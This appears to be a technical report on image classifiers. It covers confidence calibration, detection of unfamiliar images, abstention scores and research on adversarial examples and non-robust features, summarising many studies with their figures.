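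Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three later networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to predict hidden parts of images. All three were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy.

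Temperature scaling largely corrected this, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older transformer's to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore a uniform lack of confidence, which adjusting a single number can fix. The Swin Transformer, another of the older networks compared, hardly improved.

### What might cause the underconfidence

Hekler and colleagues compared already trained networks that differ in many ways at once, and they say separating the causes would require large new training runs. Label smoothing is the candidate cause with the best evidence. It moves part of each training target from the true class to all classes equally. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, a common setting, the target for the true class is 0.9001 instead of 1, and the target for every other class is 0.0001 instead of 0. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit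 by log(0.9001/0.0001) ≈ 9.1, and higher confidence than that increases the loss.

This label smoothing would lower the confidence of an otherwise calibrated network by about a tenth. At ConvNeXt's accuracy, that would produce a gap of about 0.086, close to the measured 0.094. Label smoothing could therefore account for the underconfidence, though the close match doesn't establish that it does.

Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing directly by training copies of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed copies looked best calibrated, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how badly the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the copy trained without smoothing was best calibrated at every level of corruption. Smoothing shifted the average confidence without making confidence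 a better guide to accuracy. The only strongly underconfident model family in their comparison was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

Mixing images could have a similar effect. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Both methods train the network to be moderately confident on mixed images, which may also make it less confident than it should be on ordinary photographs. This mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed, since neither study isolated the effect of mixing.

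Most of the evidence is against pretraining as an explanation for differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In the comparison by Hekler and colleagues, the well-calibrated older transformer and the underconfident ConvNeXt were both pretrained on the large version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes, so the amount of data can't explain why their calibration differs. Training to predict hidden parts of images can't explain it either, because BEiT and EVA were trained that way and ConvNeXt wasn't.

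### Corrupted and unusual images

A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary test images may be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. Researchers often test this with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Minderer and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with severity, though more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for other model families. Calibration also worsened less in larger networks than in smaller ones.

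Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA instead fell as the corruption got worse. These three models' ECE was also 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, than on the original images. The older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher on ImageNet-V2.

This improvement is partly accidental. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86, and blur reduces the accuracy to 0.77 without changing the confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy disappears, although the network's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in their underconfident model family. After temperature scaling on ordinary images, that family's ECE rose with corruption, as the other families' did.

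It also means that temperature scaling can make calibration worse. If it first raises the confidence in this example to 0.86, the same blur produces a gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy instead of none. In line with this, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The three more elaborate corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels.

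Correction helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Even so, the newer networks generally had lower expected calibration error after correction than the older ones, including on ImageNet-A.

*TrustMix* (2026) describes a correction that may avoid part of the problem, although engineers also fit it only on ordinary images. At the highest level of corruption, it had or tied for the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its advantage in cross-entropy was less consistent. The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-152 and a standard vision transformer, so they don't show whether the method would help EVA.

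### Four sets of medical images

Medical datasets are often much smaller than ImageNet and have few, unevenly sized classes. Hekler and colleagues took a ResNet, a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four medical tasks:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
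| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four diagnoses |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

On all four, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they favour local patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, and less well on the other three tasks. More flexible corrections, which had outperformed it on ImageNet, were less reliable here. The smallest dataset also limits how precisely anyone can measure ECE. Even if all 780 ultrasound images were available for testing, each of 15 equal bins would hold only 52. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 90% accuracy in every bin would still have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

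The researchers also corrupted the skin images with general effects such as blur and with defects typical of clinical pictures, such as black corners. This time, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same architectures had behaved differently on ImageNet, so Hekler and colleagues attribute the difference to training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images. But the further training on skin lesions changed the training method as well as the images, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

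### When human labellers disagree

All of these measurements assume that each image has one correct label, but people disagree about some images. If 70% of labellers see a cat and 30% see a dog, researchers usually record "cat" and discard the other votes. A classifier that answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.98 then counts as right, although a randomly chosen person would agree with it only 70% of the time.

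Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, propose that confidence should match this chance of agreement. To measure the error, they draw one human label at random for each image, compute ECE, and average the result over 100 draws.

The first test used synthetic data with three clusters of points. Labellers always agreed about the outer clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the usual expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the ECE against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label in the middle cluster was always the same, so the temperature was fitted as if those points were certain. The resulting temperature of 0.62 raised confidence when it should have fallen.

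The test on real images used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Temperatures were fitted on half of the images, and expected calibration error (ECE) was measured against individual human labels on the other half. The ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate and the vision transformer 98.1%.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | ResNet-50: T | ResNet-50: ECE | Vision transformer: T | Vision transformer: ECE |
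|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature scaling | – | 4.97% | – | 4.99% |
| Majority label | 2.03 | 4.29% | 2.04 | 4.48% |
| All human labels | 3.18 | 1.51% | 3.07 | 0.85% |
| One random human label per image | 3.14 | 1.45% | 3.07 | 0.81% |

One label per image is enough because the procedure fits only one number from 5,000 images, so the randomness in the labels averages out. Each label has to come from a randomly chosen person rather than a majority vote. A more flexible correction with majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, which indicates that the problem was the labels rather than the method.

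When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues smooth them by an amount based on the network's average confidence. This reduced the ECE to 1.57% for the ResNet and 2.37% for the transformer. The method relies on the network being unsure about roughly as many images as people are. It helped much less with a transformer for skin lesions, where ECE fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The skin-lesion results are also weaker evidence, because the labellers were simulated in a way that made every image of a given class equally ambiguous. Real doctors find some melanomas obvious and others difficult.

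Human votes are also an imperfect standard, because some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H may come from careless answers rather than ambiguous images. A network fitted to those careless answers will be less confident than it should be.

The finding of underconfidence on ImageNet also depends on treating one label per image as correct. If people would disagree about how to label many of those images, some of ConvNeXt's apparent underconfidence may be appropriate. Tao and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA, so this remains open.

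Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found a much smaller effect on the same images with a different measure. Dogah trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10, three times each, and fitted two temperatures for each network, one to majority labels and the other to the human label distributions of half of CIFAR-10H. The second temperature was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high as the first. On the other half of CIFAR-10H, it gave a better Brier score against the human distributions, but only by 0.002 to 0.003.

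The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. In Tao and colleagues' study, fitting to all human labels also improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.112 to 0.110 for the ResNet and from 0.106 to 0.102 for the transformer. The Brier score squares each difference, so correcting a confidence that is 0.04 too high reduces the predicted class's part of the score by only about 0.0016.

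Part of Dogah's gap may come from how the two temperatures were chosen rather than from the labels. The first minimised cross-entropy, while the second minimised the Brier score, which was also the measure of success. Dogah reports that the gap grew with network size, but a rise from 0.002 to 0.003 across three sizes is weak evidence. The difference between images and language is much clearer. On pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one follows from the other, the average gap was 0.079, about 28 times as large as for images. People disagree far more often about such sentences than about the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

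## Tests of confidence on unfamiliar images

Every image in the calibration checks belonged to one of the network's classes, even if blur or noise made it hard to recognise. In use, a classifier of handwritten digits may also receive a picture of a shoe. The softmax values of the ten digits must still sum to one, so the network's confidence on the shoe is at least 0.1 and could be as high as 0.99. Researchers test how well confidence can be used to detect images that belong to none of the known classes, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Confidence works better for this than the theory might suggest, but it misses some images that can be detected with other scores.

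### The standard test

Researchers mix familiar test images, from the network's own classes, with unfamiliar ones from an unrelated dataset, and rank them all by confidence. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.95 and 0.50. The familiar image has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. A random ranking gives 50% and a perfect one 100%. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly calibrated network can still have a high one.

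Pearce and colleagues collected results from earlier studies, in which confidence alone had an AUROC of 75% to 99%. Methods designed for the task typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. These tests use ordinary pictures, so the theorem about scaled-up inputs doesn't contradict the results.

### Why confidence falls on unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons, one about the final layer and one about the layers before it. Roughly, an unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than 95% of the training images only if it lands closer to a boundary in feature space than they do. Under simplifying assumptions, the region where this happens is largest when the class weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread out, as in the simplex arrangement that trained networks approach.

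One experiment tested this explanation by freezing the final layer's weight vectors in various arrangements and training the other layers of a small convolutional network on three MNIST digits. Fashion-MNIST clothing served as the unfamiliar images. Test accuracy was around 99.5% in every arrangement, but the AUROC for telling digits from clothing varied widely and was high only when the weight vectors were evenly spread or free to train. Since only the final layer's arrangement differed, this is good evidence that the arrangement matters, although the experiment covered just three digits and one unfamiliar dataset.

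When the weight vectors are unevenly arranged, confidence can be misleading because it can rise as the activations turn away from the nearest vector. For example, if the weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (1, 0) point exactly along the first vector and have a confidence of 0.67. Turning them to (0.9, −0.44) raises the confidence to 0.70, because they also move further from the third vector. With three evenly arranged classes, turning away from the nearest weight vector always lowers the confidence.

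The second reason is that the earlier layers filter out whatever doesn't help separate the training classes, so unfamiliar images tend to produce the short or unusual activation vectors described earlier. Pearce and colleagues checked this by training a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and then showing it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable elements of the digits. In another experiment, adding convolutional layers kept improving the AUROC after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that deeper networks filter more strongly.

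The filtering doesn't always shorten the activation vectors. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the evidence for shorter vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the pattern doesn't hold for networks in general.

### Far from the boundary and far from the training images

Low confidence indicates that an image is near a boundary, but an unfamiliar image can be far from every boundary and every training image. Two other scores use different information.

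The energy score is

log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over the logits of all classes. Some papers reverse the sign, but here a higher score means a more familiar image. The score equals the highest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence, so it retains the size of the logits, which softmax discards.

To compute a density score, researchers fit a probability distribution to the activations of the training images, often one Gaussian per class. They treat an image as unfamiliar if its activations fall where the density is low. This method does not use the decision boundaries.

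The three-class collapsed arrangement from the section on training shows how the scores differ. Suppose the network also has a third activation, which is zero on all training images and has zero weight for every class. If the Gaussians are narrow and round, the density score depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest class mean.

| Activations | Feature distance | Confidence | Logit margin | Energy score | Distance to nearest class mean |
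|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a class mean | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 2.60 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 3.02 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 2 |

The point (0, 0, 0) looks less familiar than the class mean on every score. The point (3, 0, 0) is far from both the boundary and the training images, yet it looks more familiar than the class mean on confidence, margin and energy. Only the density score shows that it is unfamiliar. The point (1, 0, 2) has exactly the same logits as the class mean, so any score based on logits is the same for both.

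Energy scores can distinguish images that have nearly the same confidence. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images to which a ResNet-56 gave confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the second image's true class 27th. The images' energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08, respectively. When confidence is this close to 1, the energy score almost equals the highest logit, so the second image scored lower because its highest logit was smaller.

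Akhavan Attar and colleagues also argue that energy measures how common an image is, because you can define a probability density over images that is proportional to the exponential of the energy score. But cross-entropy training doesn't fit that density to the data, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score without changing its softmax values or its loss. Researchers therefore need to test whether energy reflects familiarity on each network.

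### How much of the failure comes from overlap

Density scores also fail if a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same activations. Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens by training a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and using the other four as unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 87.7% for confidence, 88.4% for softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes) and 92.6% for a density score based on a mixture of Gaussians.

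They attribute the 4.2-point gap between entropy and density to two weaknesses of softmax. Some unfamiliar images land far beyond the training images, like (3, 0, 0) in the table, and some training images are ambiguous and rightly have low confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, almost two thirds of the shortfall, to overlap in feature space. For example, a network trained on three types of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified MNIST digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

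The 7.4 points may overstate the overlap, because they also include any error in fitting the Gaussians. Still, the finding suggests that better scores can solve only part of the problem, and that solving the rest requires different activations.

Pretraining may help a classifier distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on satellite photographs, cancer tissue, pets, flowers or bean plants. Confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 99.0%, and density with almost 100%. This test was easier, though, because the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training images. The tissue classifier, for example, was tested on pictures such as pets and flowers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on CIFAR and ImageNet get worse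 when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein compared scores on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. For each score, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images and counted the unfamiliar ones it also accepted. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) measured the AUROC of 17 scores on two CIFAR-100 networks and three ImageNet networks. The table gives the averages.

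| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted, 44 networks | AUROC, five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 79.2% |
| Highest logit | 49.0% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 80.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 83.6% |
| CORE | – | 84.9% |

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to one of the closest training activations. The Mahalanobis score is a density score that fits a Gaussian of the same shape to every class. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean, giving less weight to directions in which the training activations vary more. The normalised version first divides each activation vector by its length.

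Müller and Hein explain that normalising helps because it removes differences in length between activation vectors. In a Swin transformer, these lengths varied far more than they would if every class followed a Gaussian of the same shape. Images with short vectors ended up close to a class mean whether or not they were familiar, so the Mahalanobis score accepted many unfamiliar ones. Pictures with a single uniform colour, for example, often produce short vectors. Confidence, by contrast, detects unfamiliar images more easily when their vectors are short. In tests on 17 sets of artificial images, the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted at least 10% of the images in ten sets, while the normalised score did so in none.

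The average may understate the improvement, because most of the standard test sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, from which researchers had removed such images, normalising reduced the acceptance rate for unfamiliar images by 10.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.6 across all five sets.

CORE, a score proposed by Yang and colleagues, splits the activation vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder. For familiar images of the same class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction, and 13 training images per class are enough to estimate it. CORE measures how well an image's remainder matches that direction, puts this measure and the energy score on the same scale, and adds them. The two measures work better together than separately; the remainder measure alone had an average AUROC of 81.3%. But when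 a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on the similar images of CIFAR-10, CORE reached only 77.4%, while energy alone reached 79.2%.

No score was best in every test. One combination of nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores did best on a CIFAR-100 ResNet, with 87.7%, but reached only 71.2% on an ImageNet vision transformer. On the same transformer, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC rose from 44.8%, which is worse than chance, to 77.8% when it used all the training images for reference instead of 1% of them. The five-network averages in the table use the 1% sample for ImageNet, which is probably part of why the nearest-neighbour average is low.

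CORE's advantage over confidence is 5.7 points, only slightly more than the 1 to 5 points that Pearce and colleagues found typical in 2021. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. In Müller and Hein's tests, 72.0% of unfamiliar images passed the confidence test with a ResNet-50, but 27.0% passed with a large EVA-02 transformer pretrained on much more data.

### Abstaining from an answer

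A classifier can use any of these scores to abstain. If the score is below a threshold, the classifier gives no answer and passes the image to a person. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and a threshold rejects 200 images, including 70 of the misclassified ones. Coverage is then 80%, and the error falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. Raising the threshold usually reduces both coverage and selective error.

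Detecting unfamiliar images is only part of this task, because a perfect detector would still accept every familiar image that the network misclassifies. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier findings that many detectors which identify unfamiliar images better than confidence does are worse than confidence at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) tested abstention on ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar images together, counting any answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong. They recommend logit margin over confidence, partly because the ranking by confidence depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose that in a ten-class problem, one image's second-highest logit is 1 below its highest and the rest are far lower, while another image's nine other logits are each 1.5 below its highest. Their confidences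 are 0.73 and 0.33. Multiplying all the logits by five changes the confidences to 0.993 and 0.995, so the second image now ranks higher. The ranking by margin doesn't change, and as the scale grows, the ranking by confidence approaches it.

In a simulation with four clusters of points, rejecting points by margin removed those near any boundary, while rejecting them by confidence mainly removed those near the centre, where all four regions meet. Margin worked better until the researchers moved the points so far that the clusters were thoroughly mixed.

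The tests also included EVA, which has an accuracy of 88.8% on ImageNet. The table shows the selective error averaged over coverages up to 10%, meaning that the classifier answers at most the 10% of images with the highest scores.

| Score | Ordinary images | Ordinary and unfamiliar | Ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.16% | 1.04% | 0.34% |
| Softmax confidence | 3.20% | 13.1% | 5.21% |
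| Energy | 8.13% | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.99% | 1.18% | 1.24% |

About a quarter of the images in the second mixture are unfamiliar, so a classifier that answered every image would have an error of about 34%. The error is barely lower even among the images that energy ranks highest. Fewer than 2% of the images in the third mixture are unfamiliar, so its errors are lower. The differences are much smaller when averaged over all coverages. On the second mixture, the average error is 11.7% for margin, 12.6% for confidence and 10.8% for nearest neighbour.

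Margin does not always work better than confidence. On photographs from wildlife cameras, some at new locations, margin's average error at coverages up to 10% was 1.84%, compared with 1.38% for confidence. Over all coverages, the two methods' average errors were almost equal.

Liang and colleagues measured the whole trade-off on the test images but did not settle how to choose a threshold in advance. A threshold that gives a 2% error on ordinary images may give a much higher one when unfamiliar images are common. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) propose a very cautious rule in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*. For each class, they average the softmax values of the correctly classified training images. The classifier answers only if a new image's softmax values are closer to that average than those of any misclassified training image. This rule prevents errors on the training images,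 but a single confident mistake among them can make the classifier reject most images of a class. The rule also can't exclude an unfamiliar image whose softmax values match the average.

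## Experiments on which image cues the boundary follows

To find out which patterns in a photograph determine its class, researchers alter images in a controlled way, before or after training, and measure how the predictions change. They run these experiments because distances and confidences reveal little about those patterns. The experiments have established that networks use faint patterns people can't see, but researchers still disagree about how much networks depend on texture rather than shape.

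### Useful cues and robust cues

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns that help to classify photographs. These patterns, which they call features, are what this report calls cues.

A cue is a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a cue is useful if the average of y · f(**x**) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within a fixed limit, to make y · f(**x**) as low as possible. A cue that is useful but not robust is called non-robust.

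For example, suppose f is an image's position along one direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation s of those positions. A perturbation of length ε can then change f by ε/s. If two cues both have an average of 0.6 and ε is 0.5, the average for a strong pattern with s = 5 drops only to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the pattern is robust. The average for a faint pattern with s = 0.1 drops to 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, so an attacker can make the pattern indicate the wrong class on almost every image.

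Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any cue that predicts the label, even one that an attacker could reverse. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two Gaussian classes, adversarial training shifts weight away from directions in which the images vary little.

### A dataset without the fragile cues

To test their proposal, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 from which they tried to remove the non-robust cues. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially to make it rely mainly on robust cues. For each training photograph, say of a cat, they picked another at random, say of a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps to make the robust network's last hidden layer respond as it did to the cat, and labelled the result "cat". The cues that the robust network uses then match the label, while any other cues come from the truck and are unrelated to the label.

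As a control, they built another dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on both datasets without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Perturbation lengths are measured with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Unperturbed | Perturbations up to 0.25 | Perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
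| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made the network much more robust, so its fragility depends on the data as well as on the training method. Other architectures trained on these datasets gave the same results, which is evidence that the images don't simply encode the first network's weights. But training on the robust dataset gave only part of the benefit of adversarial training.

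### A dataset with labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from non-robust cues alone. For each photograph, they chose a new class and searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps out of 255 for a typical pixel value. They then labelled the perturbed image with the new class.

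In the random-label version, the researchers drew each new class at random. In the fixed-label version, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". To a person, both versions look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on unmodified photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

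| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random-label version, the visible cues in an image are unrelated to its label. In the fixed-label version, they are misleading. On an ordinary photograph of a deer, they indicate "dog", and only the faint cues indicate "deer". The network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint cues.

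Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network had a very different effect. Accuracy was 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed labels. The fixed-label network had learned the visible cues, so it gave most test images the next class on the list.

Shared non-robust cues would also explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust cues in medical images.

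### Replies to the experiments

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust cues. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels. This explanation works less well for the fixed-label version, where any trace of the new class competes with a clearly visible picture of the old one.

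The definition also has a gap, which Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust cue can produce a mixture that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part is useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that networks couldn't have learned to classify new photographs from such mixtures.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unmodified images that all had wrong labels, and the network still classified the original test images better than chance. Wallace regards the experiment with perturbed images as another case of learning from errors. Wrong labels from a trained network carry information about what that network has learned, so a student network's success is weaker evidence about the perturbations than it first appears.

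Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but are not based on any property of the data. These perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. This result limits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because they had not claimed that every perturbation uses a real cue. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they welcomed the comments as refinements.

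Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful cue should help with more than one kind of training. They trained networks without labels on the robust and non-robust datasets described above, which were built by matching activations. The networks learned, for example, to fill in hidden parts of an image or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any training method was 0.79 with the robust dataset and 0.31 with the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13.

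Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust cues are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. But training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern in an image that otherwise looks like a truck. The low ratios therefore don't show that the pattern is missing from ordinary photographs or useless for classifying them.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a stronger search for perturbations, to attack networks trained on the robust dataset. With perturbations of length 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found. When the attack could change every pixel value by up to 4/255, accuracy was about 12%. The robust dataset therefore gives some protection, but much less than adversarial training.

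### Separating real cues from one network's quirks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they then used Nakkiran's method, which searches for perturbations that fool one network but not other copies of it, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8% respectively, about what guessing would give.

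Crawford and colleagues tested whether perturbations found by an ordinary attack relied on real cues or on quirks of the attacked network. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights, measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average softmax values, and divided this by the typical difference between images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the image had changed class, which suggests a real cue. A score near 0 suggests a quirk.

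When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, about 51% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.05. The share fell to 32% at a limit of 3/255 and to 0.1% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones mostly alter cues that several networks share. Because the copies have the same architecture, the score can't separate a property of the data from a weakness common to all networks of that architecture.

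The two kinds of perturbation also differ in stability. Crawford and colleagues took images of both kinds and applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's class 95% of the time, while images perturbed by Nakkiran's method went back to their original class 86% of the time.

The scores also help to explain why training on the robust dataset gives less robustness than adversarial training. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training but 2.0% after ordinary training on the robust dataset. More than 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored above 0.1, so most of them did not depend on quirks of that network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust cues again, because robust cues are partly made up of smaller,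 fragile ones. Removing fragile cues from a dataset is therefore harder than the robust dataset's designers assumed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the sensitivity to overlapping directions inside the network, which the next section covers.

### Fine detail that misleads on ordinary photographs

Non-robust cues could also cause mistakes on images nobody has attacked. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true for 4.3%.

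Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the photographs and tested the ordinary network again. Its accuracy on the 4.3% of photographs it had misclassified rose from zero to 31.8%. On the 10.0% that only this network had classified correctly, stronger filtering reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. They concluded that fine detail had misled the network on the first group and helped it on the second.

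The improvement is weaker evidence than the decline. The researchers chose the 4.3% of images because the ordinary network got them wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy on them. Some of these images probably lie close to a boundary, where many small changes would alter the class. Cropping 2% from the edges, for example, removed about a third of the images from the group and added a similar number of new ones.

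Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of misclassified images with the coarse structure of images that both networks classified correctly. The resulting images received the misclassified image's wrong class in only 0.17% of cases. The detail's misleading effect therefore depended on the rest of the image.

### The boundary is distant where cues are missing

If the boundary depends on useful cues, it should be close to images along directions that separate the classes and far from them along others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They used DeepFool, the search for the nearest boundary point described earlier, but let it change an image only along chosen directions.

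The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separates two classes and the other 99 contain only noise. In a trained network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when the search for the boundary could combine all the noise directions, and 102 when it could use only three of them. The network had learned to ignore most changes that don't help tell the classes apart.

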